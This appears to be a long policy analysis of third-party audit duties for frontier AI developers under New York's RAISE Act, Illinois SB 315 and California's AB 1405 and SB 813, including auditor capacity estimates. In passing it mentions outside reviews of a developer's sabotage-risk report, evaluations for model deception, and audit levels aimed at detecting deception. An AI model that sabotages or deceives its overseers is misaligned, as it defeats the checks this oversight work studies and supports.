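From December 19 to March 27, New York had a signed law and an amendment to it in progress. Legislators introduced the Assembly version of the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Gounardes filed the Senate version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), two days later. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* shows only one version of the Senate bill, which passed the Senate 58 to 1 on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11.

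Lawyers therefore had good reason to be cautious about which rules would apply. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the new bill would make significant changes "if passed". Neither text contained an audit requirement, so there was no uncertainty on that point. But a client could easily have thought otherwise, because the firm's summary of the signed act combined the audit from the June 3 text with the lower fines from the December deal.

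The June text was to take effect on March 19, 2026, the 90th day after it became law. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment postponing that date to January 1, 2027. The stricter act, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases, therefore appears to have been in force on paper for about a week. If the audit clause had survived, developers' duty to hire an auditor would also have begun on March 19.

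### What New York has instead

The final law relies on developers to disclose their use of outside assessors. The sponsors made this requirement slightly stronger than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, while California requires developers to describe only their approach.

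The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that promises outside review in its framework has to carry it out. If Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, committed to an outside assessment before every release and then skipped one, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Larkspur could avoid that risk by not committing to outside assessments.

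The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers must pay for the office, register with it every two years, and normally send it quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries give officials more regular information than the June text would have, but the developers write them. The law does not expressly give the office power to inspect developers' records to verify the summaries.

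### Whether the new office could require audits

Under section 1429 of the New York State Senate's amendment, the office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power.

The argument for an audit rule would rest on the first power. The law requires developers to comply with their frameworks, and the office could argue that it cannot implement that duty without independent checks on compliance.

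That argument would probably fail. The second power concerns information, and its examples, such as sending frameworks to the office, involve material that a developer already has, whereas hiring an auditor is a different kind of duty. The attorney general can also seek fines for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow a framework, but not for breaking one of the office's rules. A developer that refused to hire an auditor might therefore face no fine unless the rule also required it to publish the auditor's report.

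The bill's history would also help a developer challenge such a rule. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on restrictions of their own. A developer could argue that the case against an audit rule is stronger, because legislators had written an audit duty and then removed it.

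The office could more easily defend a rule requiring more disclosure about outside reviews, such as how long each evaluator had with a model, who paid for the work, and whether anyone independent had checked compliance with the framework. A developer could still answer that nobody had checked, but customers and officials would know.

From 2028, the office must also send an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders, in which it can recommend changes to the law. Gounardes proposed a bill in May 2026, before the first report was due, to require annual third-party verification, which suggests he thinks an audit duty needs new legislation.

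## Why Illinois kept the audit duty

The audit clause first appeared in Illinois's SB 315 on May 11, 2026, and both houses approved it within 16 days. Six industry groups objected, mostly because they thought nobody was yet qualified to do the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that would have to hire auditors, supported the bill.

Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, gave the most direct explanation of why the audit clause survived. He told Capitol News Illinois that he had consulted House legal staff and that a working group of lawmakers had researched whether firms could do the audits. They concluded that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could, so "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill" (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). California and New York legislators left no comparable explanation for removing theirs.

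### How the bill passed

Legislators were discussing audits before May. An earlier bill by Didech, *HB4705* (Illinois General Assembly), combined audits of large frontier developers with child-protection plans for chatbots and rulemaking by the attorney general. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version before switching to SB 315, which kept the audits but left out the child-protection duties. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that SB 315 came out of talks among the main interested parties, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had hired lobbyists in the state capital.

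The first version of the clause closely resembled those in California's SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act. On May 13 the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee that he saw nothing in the Illinois clause "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. He was right, because the clause required only that the auditor be an independent third party and follow best practices. The committee still approved it 13 to 0, and Edly-Allen filed a much longer clause six days later. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's May 11 and May 19 texts. The May 19 provisions shown all became law.

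| | May 11 text | May 19 text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence, including experience with frontier safety experts |
| Financial ties between auditor and developer | No specific rule | No financial interest in each other and no results-based fees |
| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance it identifies | Whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations |
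| Developer's control over the auditor's work | None stated | Limits on copying, note-taking and removing documents |
| What the state can get on request | A report with only the redactions that federal law requires | A report with redactions for trade secrets, security and other listed reasons |
| Federal rules that can replace the act | No need to include audits | Must include equivalent audits |

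CNHI reported that the amendments followed requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that had also sponsored California's SB 53. It did not report who asked for which change. The rules on competence and financial ties addressed Curran's objection, while the wider redactions and the limits on note-taking favored developers. Auditors in Illinois will therefore have to be better qualified than the first version required, but they can leave minor failures out of their reports, and officials may see less of what they write.

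The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Curran and the House Republican leader, Tony McCombie, were among the lawmakers who signed on as leading co-sponsors that day, according to LegiScan. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) later cited the rules on auditors' expertise and conflicts of interest.

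Governor JB Pritzker announced on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing the bill. The following week, two trade associations asked him to veto it. One of the requests, NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026), suggested an amendatory veto as a way to remove only the audits. An amendatory veto lets an Illinois governor send a bill back with specific changes for legislators to accept. Pritzker signed the whole bill on July 6. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* quotes him as wanting "innovation with security", but neither JURIST nor Dougherty, who covered the ceremony, quotes him on audits.

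### Why two developers and a safety group supported it

OpenAI had opposed earlier state bills. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, it argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. In August 2025, when SB 53 still had its audit clause, OpenAI urged California to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements (OpenAI, 2025).

By May 2026 OpenAI had a different strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism." The idea is that if enough large states pass matching laws, they create a national standard without Congress. In statements that month, it praised SB 315 for promoting "accountability" but did not mention audits. It explicitly endorsed audits on July 15, nine days after the signing. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed "independent, objective audits" among three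 core elements that state laws should share.

Anthropic told WIRED that it was the first AI developer to support SB 315 (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a baseline for "every leading AI developer". A year earlier, Anthropic had asked California only for light-touch disclosure rules.

Both companies publicly supported SB 315 by May 13, when its audits were still due to begin in January 2027. The bill already let developers redact published documents, but it did not yet let them restrict an auditor's copying and note-taking. The companies may have expected amendments, and Anthropic asked for some, but neither waited for the audits to be delayed before supporting the bill.

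Neither company fully explained why it would accept an audit. One likely reason is that both already published safety frameworks, so they would be paying someone to check promises they had made. Fernandez's comment suggests another reason, that a legal duty would also bind their competitors.

In 2025, the Secure AI Project promoted a version of SB 53 without audits, but it argued for audits in Illinois. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED that AI companies currently "grade their own homework". After the signing, Wisor acknowledged to Dougherty that a developer could follow its own framework exactly and still release a risky model. He wanted outsiders to have more say in whether a model is ready for release.

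### What opponents said about auditors and standards

The most common objection was that Illinois would be requiring a service that did not yet exist. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said there was "no company in the United States that's actually accredited or credentialed" to audit frontier models, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, wrote that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on the standards they should follow.

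The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made the same argument in its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), warning that audits without agreed standards could become "process for process's sake". Two sentences in its letter almost exactly match testimony NetChoice had submitted ten days earlier, including the claim that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" for these audits existed. The two groups probably worked from shared text, so their submissions should not count as separate assessments of the market.

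CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia was doing. Virginia had told a state department to examine whether it could license independent verification organizations to check AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. Those organizations would have a harder job than Illinois auditors because they would have to judge whether a system was safe enough, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. Virginia could reasonably find that no organization is ready to judge safety, but that would not show that nobody can do the Illinois audit.

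TechNet, another technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This objection applies more strongly to the amended clause than to the original, which required the auditor to report any noncompliance it identified. The amended clause is more lenient, but it requires the auditor to judge whether compliance was substantial and whether deviations were material, and the act defines neither term.

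Other objections applied less closely to the bill. Kudon complained that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers, but only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to hire an auditor. He replied that growing AI companies would soon pass that threshold. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) criticized a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, but neither was in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier. NetChoice may have been relying partly on an earlier bill, and it left these points out of its letter to Pritzker.

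Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". The May 19 amendments had already partly addressed this risk by letting developers keep auditors on their premises and restrict copying.

### How far the delay to 2028 answered them

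The extra year gave audit firms about 18 months after the signing to hire people and develop methods. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this enough time and argued that the law itself would encourage firms to develop the expertise. The delay also applied to the framework duty, so developers gained the same time to write commitments that an auditor could check.

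NetChoice had anticipated this answer. It objected that the bill gave nobody the job of writing a standard or certifying auditors, so there could still be no standard and no certified auditors in 2028. "This is not a complaint that the market needs time to develop", it wrote to Pritzker. NetChoice was largely right about this gap. The rulemaking power in Didech's earlier bill might have helped, but SB 315 did not include it.

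The audit's narrow scope is a better answer than the delay, because an auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of catastrophic risk to check whether a company kept its promises. But the NYU center noted that several developers' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". It suggested that the state's emergency management agency issue nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

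### How conditions differed from Sacramento and Albany

The table compares conditions while each bill still had its audit clause.

| | California SB 53, 2025 | New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Illinois SB 315, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers recorded in support | None | None | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What the auditor would check | The developer's own protocol | Safety duties in the statute, including a ban on unreasonable risk | Mainly the developer's own framework |
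| Start of audits | 2030 | 90 days after enactment | 2028 |
| Governor's stance | Had vetoed SB 1047, no recorded view on audits | No recorded view on audits | Promised to sign on the day of the House vote |
| Similar laws in other states | None | None | California's in force, New York's signed |
| Time the clause was in the bill before deletion or final vote | About seven weeks | About three months | 16 days |

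SB 53 is the most useful comparison because its audit requirement was at least as narrow as the Illinois one and would have started two years later, yet California legislators deleted it. A narrow scope and a late start may have made the Illinois clause easier to defend, but they were not enough to keep California's in the bill. Scope and timing could still help explain why New York's clause failed, since it was broad and would have applied almost immediately.

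There is better evidence that company support helped Illinois keep the audit duty. Didech told The Center Square that the companies' backing showed they were able and willing to work under the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says it "didn't hurt" that a key voice in the debate had changed its mind, apparently meaning OpenAI. But a legislature can pass an audit clause without developers' support. California's passed SB 1047 with one in 2024 despite OpenAI's opposition, and Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill.

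Pritzker's stance mattered most after the legislature had voted. He made his public promise too late to influence either house, though legislators may have learned his view privately. Some accounts of the Illinois law overstate the contrast with New York. The NYU center wrote that New York had passed a similar audit requirement before negotiators removed it, and Dougherty reported that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough. The bill texts support neither account, because New York legislators deleted the clause before they voted. Of the four bills, only SB 1047 and SB 315 still had an audit clause when they reached a governor.

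The earlier California and New York laws gave Illinois a text that large developers had already accepted, so negotiators could concentrate on the audit and a few other additions. But those laws also let opponents such as Kudon argue that the audit broke the principle that all three states would follow the same framework. OpenAI weakened his case by treating the audit as an acceptable addition to that framework.

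The bill's quick passage may also have helped the audit duty survive. The House voted only six days after the Senate, and the Consumer Technology Association, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress sent their written objections after the Senate vote. But opponents already knew about audits from Didech's earlier bill, and TechNet and Kudon's group testified before the Senate voted.

Concern about AI had also grown since 2025. Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported their own models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon. At the signing, Didech alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

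Comparing three states is not enough to separate most of these influences. Company support, earlier laws in other states, a willing governor and greater public concern were all present in Illinois, and none is recorded in California or New York while those states' bills still contained audit clauses. The influences also affected one another. OpenAI said it supported SB 315 partly because California and New York already had similar laws, and its support may have made the bill safer for Pritzker to sign. Trade group opposition and the Trump administration's hostility to state AI laws explain little of the difference, because Illinois legislators faced both and kept the clause.

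### Where implementation stands in December 2026

From January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. It must also pay a share of the agency's costs. Under the text the General Assembly passed, the agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The agency must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should be the first official indication of which companies will need an auditor in 2028.

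The agency does not appear to have published any rules or guidance on audits by early December 2026, and the act does not require it to. It is unclear whether any developer has signed an audit contract or whether anyone has challenged the act in court.

Lawyers are advising developers to prepare early. Morrison Foerster recommends identifying possible auditors before 2028, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial could reveal a vague commitment or a missing record while the company still has time to fix it. The first mandatory reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029, because the act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

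### Federal bills that could replace or override the duty

According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois lets a federal regime substitute for the state's only if it also requires independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not have. The federal audits must cover a developer's reporting of critical safety incidents, which the Illinois audit does not cover. Read literally, the condition would therefore exclude a federal law that copied the Illinois audit clause.

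The condition also cannot stop Congress from overriding the Illinois act. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws and would not require outside evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

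The new wording would therefore determine whether the Illinois clause survives. Illinois does not license auditors, so a draft without a license requirement would be no weaker on that point. A federal law that overrode state audit duties without requiring developers to hire an evaluator every year would be a much bigger change, and Anthropic, which helped pass the Illinois duty, would have helped end it.

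OpenAI also wants a national law. In July, Lehane called a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward", but he did not say how the draft treated audits or state laws. He wanted federal experts to lead the testing of the most advanced models, and he also wanted developers to undergo independent audits. Federal testing would then cover what a model can do, and an audit like Illinois's could still check whether the developer had kept its commitments.

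Congress could still pass a law that removes the Illinois duty before the first audits begin, so audit firms have a reason to be cautious about hiring specialists for 2028.

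## Whether there are enough qualified auditors

There are probably already enough people to do the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Auditors will mainly check whether a small number of companies followed their own safety frameworks, and by a rough estimate, that would take about 20 people working full-time. If auditors also had to test models and judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, the work would require many more specialists, possibly most of those now in the field. Agreed standards and independent auditors are harder to find than staff.

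### What industry groups say is missing

Complaints about a shortage of auditors usually combine several problems. *SB 813* (2026), a July bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked standards for conducting audits, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources to carry out complex audits. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, had listed the same three gaps in nearly the same words a year earlier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), so the two letters probably don't reflect separate studies of the market.

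Only the last of those gaps concerns people and money, so hiring more auditors would not fix the other two. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew a similar conclusion from the Chamber's letter. The committee saw the main obstacle as the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep them independent.

The letters were also about AI audits of every kind, including audits of software that makes decisions about individual people. A law like the Illinois act covers far fewer companies, so an audit market too small for all of those audits could still be large enough for the ones the law requires.

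### Who could do the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the organizations assessing frontier AI safety had only a few hundred full-time staff doing that work around the end of 2025. The figures are approximate, and the field has probably grown since. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research or AVERI, which could gain work or influence from an audit requirement, so the paper's more optimistic conclusions should be read with some caution.

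| Possible auditor | Staff | Relevant experience | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 21 to 50 | Model evaluations and some reviews of companies' risk assessments | Depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal documents |
| Apollo Research | About 15 to 20 | Model evaluations, mainly for deception | Depends on developers for the same access |
| Security firms | No count for AI work | Security audits and attempts to break into clients' systems | Developers pay them as clients |
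| Large accounting firms | Far more than these audits need, but few known frontier AI specialists | Financial audits and reviews of internal controls | Some may also sell developers consulting or other services |
| AVERI | 14 planned | Research on auditing and advocacy for it | Accepts free use of developers' models, but no cash from them |

Government institutes also test frontier models. The largest, the UK AI Security Institute, reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. A developer probably could not hire it as an auditor under the Illinois act, so the number of specialists available for these audits is well below the total in the field.

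Security firms are the most established of these groups for the security part of the audit. Some leading developers already pay them to check whether their defenses meet widely used security standards. They could also check whether a developer protected its unreleased model weights as promised, although Brundage and colleagues say methods for the security risks specific to AI are much less developed.

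Accounting firms have the opposite strengths from METR and Apollo Research. They are used to assessing internal controls but would need help with the technical evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms hire specialist evaluators as subcontractors, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. Illinois allows this but also expects the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with such specialists. An accounting firm new to the field would therefore have to start working with them before 2028.

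AVERI will add less auditing capacity than its publicity might suggest. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. It had raised $7.5 million toward a target of $13 million, enough to fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind AI's summary of the Fortune article, which has the same title. Even if all 14 became auditors, they could staff only one or two large audits at a time.

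AVERI's funding shows how hard it is to avoid every tie to the industry. The Decoder reported that its donors include employees of AI companies. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage, adds that the institute accepts credits for using developers' models but no money from the developers. The credits have value, but an organization that studies frontier models needs some way to use those models.

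### Reviews completed so far

Outsiders have tested many frontier models but have seldom examined what a developer does internally. The closest precedents for a compliance audit are a few reviews of companies' own risk assessments.

In 2025 METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, descriptions of safeguards and information about how the company was using the models. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. An Illinois auditor will have the access needed to judge redactions in the same way, although the act does not expressly require it.

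OpenAI showed outsiders earlier drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and asked for criticism. METR's assessment of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, drew partly on what OpenAI had told METR privately about its plans. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, but competitors are not independent auditors.

None of these reviews checked a year of a company's conduct against its whole framework. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture and no established precedent for assessing its internal processes. It is unclear how many reviews have been done since. The first Illinois auditors may have experience testing models or auditing companies, but few will have audited a frontier developer.

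### How much labor the audits would need

There is no official count of the developers that will need an auditor. Illinois should publish its first list of registered large developers in 2027. Until then, a reasonable starting point is the seven companies whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compare: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most clearly exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, but it is unclear whether all of them meet the computing-power threshold, because companies don't always disclose how much computing power they used to train a model.

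The list could also be too short. A large Chinese developer that offers its models in Illinois might be covered, and a smaller company could grow past the revenue threshold. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would not be covered, however advanced its models were. Safe Superintelligence, which does not focus on selling products, may be an example.

Suppose eight developers are each audited once, and each audit takes 10 people 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. That is 38,400 hours of work. A full-time employee who works 48 weeks a year at the same hours provides 1,920 hours, so the audits would need about 20 full-time workers. The table shows how that figure changes under other assumptions, which are illustrations and not forecasts.

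| Type of audit | Developers | People per audit | Weeks per audit | Total hours | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of records | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Middle estimate | 8 | 10 | 12 | 38,400 | 20 |
| Longer audit with model testing | 12 | 15 | 24 | 172,800 | 90 |
| Year-round oversight | 12 | 20 | 48 | 460,800 | 240 |

The middle estimate would require only a small fraction of a few hundred people, while year-round oversight could require nearly all of them. The depth of the audit therefore affects the number of workers needed much more than any plausible change in the number of developers. With 12 developers instead of eight, the middle estimate would still be only 30 workers.

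The number of auditors needed at one time could exceed the annual average. If all eight developers wanted their audits in the same 12 weeks, the audits would require 80 people at once, more than METR and Apollo Research had combined. But the Illinois act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so developers and auditors could spread the work across the year.

Only some of the team would need to specialize in frontier AI. If three of the 10 were specialists and the others were accountants, lawyers and security auditors, the eight audits would need 24 specialists at the busiest time. Their total work would be equivalent to six specialists working all year. That looks achievable even if most current specialists stay in their jobs.

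Finding enough qualified auditors would become harder if other laws created demand for the same people. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed verification organization twice a year. Two audits a year of the size in the middle estimate would need 40 full-time workers. These auditors would also have to assess whether a developer's framework was adequate, so a larger share of them would need to be specialists.

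### Shortages that hiring would not fix

The first standards for outside evaluations of frontier AI deal mostly with the terms on which evaluators work. In December 2025, eight organizations, including METR, AVERI and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on results. Under the standard, evaluators should also be free to choose their methods, and they should disclose the scope of their work, their access and any limits on what they can publish.

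AEF-1 would help readers decide whether to trust an evaluator, but it does not define compliance with a safety framework. Two auditors could follow AEF-1 and still disagree about whether a developer that kept most of its commitments had substantially complied.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how thorough an audit is. The levels depend on how long the auditor spends, what the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

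| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | A model's answers, an organization chart, written statements and a limited set of internal documents | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Part of a model's internal workings, testing logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
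| 3, high | Several years | The full workings of every model, with authority to examine any concern | Not yet possible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough about the company's models, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

The authors recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought existing organizations, with help from people in related fields, could probably audit most developers at the lower levels but could not immediately meet demand for audits at the highest levels.

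The Illinois audit does not exactly match any of these levels. Its detailed assessment of internal controls resembles the company-wide part of level 2, but the act does not expressly require the auditor to test models, which even level 1 includes. A careful Illinois audit may need more than 12 weeks because of the controls assessment, though it would take less time if the auditor does not test models.

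Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. If employees of Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, invented convincing results for a weapons test, an Illinois auditor might accept them. A larger team might not do better either unless it had access to the original data or the model.

A legal duty can directly reduce the shortage of access. Evaluators now depend on what developers choose to give them. Most can only ask a model questions and study its answers, often for a few weeks or days. Illinois gives auditors a right to the materials they need for the audit, which voluntary hiring would not have achieved.

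The shortage of independent auditors may be the hardest to fix, because there are so few clients. Auditor independence rules in other industries often treat a client as a concern if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to keep every one below 15 percent. If only eight developers needed audits, such a firm would have to audit nearly all of them, leaving almost no work for competitors.

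A large accounting firm would easily stay below a limit on the share of income an auditor can earn from one client, because it has thousands of other clients. A small evaluator might stay below it by doing other work or relying on grants. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit for this reason. Illinois sets no such limit, so a specialist firm could legally earn most of its income from the developer it audits.

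Share ownership narrows the choice of auditors further, because many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that employ or used to employ them. Former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Excluding all of these people could leave too few experts, so one proposal would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

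Small auditors may also turn down work because they fear lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a critical audit could sue, and an auditor with 20 employees could have trouble paying for its defense even if its findings were correct. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might avoid the riskiest developers, where outside checks matter most, and suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practices.

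### Whether standards or a mandate should come first

Supporters of mandates argue that auditors will appear once the law gives them customers. After New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools, firms such as Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl became available to do them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) credits the law with much of the growth in auditors. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, similarly wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that new markets cause people to "pivot to fill the void".

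The example of hiring-tool audits is reasonable evidence about the number of firms, but not about the quality of their work. Auditing a hiring tool also takes less specialized knowledge than auditing a frontier developer. Many employers use hiring tools, so an auditor can find many clients, whereas a firm that trained staff for frontier audits would depend on a handful of developers.

A firm that invested in auditing frontier AI developers would also be relying on legislators not to change their minds about requiring audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed four bills from 2025 (SB 53, SB 243, SB 503 and AB 1064) that had audit clauses in earlier versions. None of those clauses had become law by July 2026. The Illinois requirement is better evidence of future demand because it has been enacted, though Congress could still override it.

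Opponents of mandates fear that auditors without standards will sell meaningless certificates to developers that shop for the easiest audit. Some supporters of audits share this concern. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than auditors can do well encourages them to cut corners. They want regular public estimates of how many audits of a given quality auditors can provide, so that legislators can match audit requirements to that capacity.

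Anthropic's position in this dispute has shifted. In 2024 it wrote that outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it was not obvious what standards would work and people should learn by trying out a system first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The company proposed a law requiring developers to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of enactment, a third of the time Illinois allowed.

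Anthropic also proposed that government publish standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and provide public or pooled funding so that they would not depend on any one developer. Anthropic would itself have to find an evaluator under this proposal, so the six-month deadline is some evidence that it did not expect a severe shortage. But Anthropic already works with outside testers, and a developer without those relationships could find that deadline much harder to meet.

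In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, observed that audits and technical standards were developing at the same time. It recommended that auditors without an agreed standard disclose their methods so that others could judge those methods. Illinois does part of this by requiring the audit report to explain its methodology, so the first reports could show which methods work if redactions don't hide too much.

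It makes little sense to wait for complete standards before requiring any audits, because auditors need access to real companies to learn which standards are workable. But the opponents are right that a mandate will not necessarily produce standards. Someone has to compare the first audits, decide which methods were good enough and stop auditors from using the others. Illinois has not given anyone that job, whereas the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give it to a federal center that would license auditors, set their standards of practice and discipline those who broke the rules.

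### California's registry and voluntary verification system

California chose to regulate AI auditors first. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which set rules for auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

AB 1405 took two years to pass. A committee held the bill back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The enacted version, printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or conducting audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

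An auditor can register without proving that it is competent. It must list its certifications, describe its procedures and name the standards it uses, but the law does not require it to pass a test, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. The registry will help show how many auditors exist and give the state some power over bad ones, but it does not provide training.

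The California law's rules on independence are clearer than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not have any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. It may not audit systems it helped design or operate, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the work being audited. A firm that earned far more from advising a developer than from auditing it might be acceptable in Illinois, but it would probably break the California rule.

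Auditors must also keep the evidence for their findings for 10 years, which the Illinois act does not require. They must follow widely recognized industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their profession's existing standards. These include the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' attestation standards, which cover checks on matters other than financial statements. The attestation standards suit a safety framework better than the financial audit standards that Illinois legislators may have had in mind. The exemption should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market, but it does not give them knowledge of frontier models.

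High fees could discourage small evaluators from joining the registry. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported a state estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The enacted law allows annual fees up to the reasonable cost of administering it. If 100 auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would owe $50,000 a year, which would matter much more to an evaluator with 15 staff than to a large accounting firm.

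It is uncertain whether AB 1405 will apply to auditors working under the Illinois act. California and Illinois both require a developer to follow its own safety framework, and a developer will probably use the same one for both states. An auditor who checks that framework for Illinois may also be assessing controls that California law requires, and so could have to register in California from 2029.

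SB 813 creates a separate, voluntary designation for auditors with expertise in AI risk. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations by January 1, 2028. Applicants will have to explain how they measure risk, show that they have enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. The organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law expressly does not require any developer to use a designated organization.

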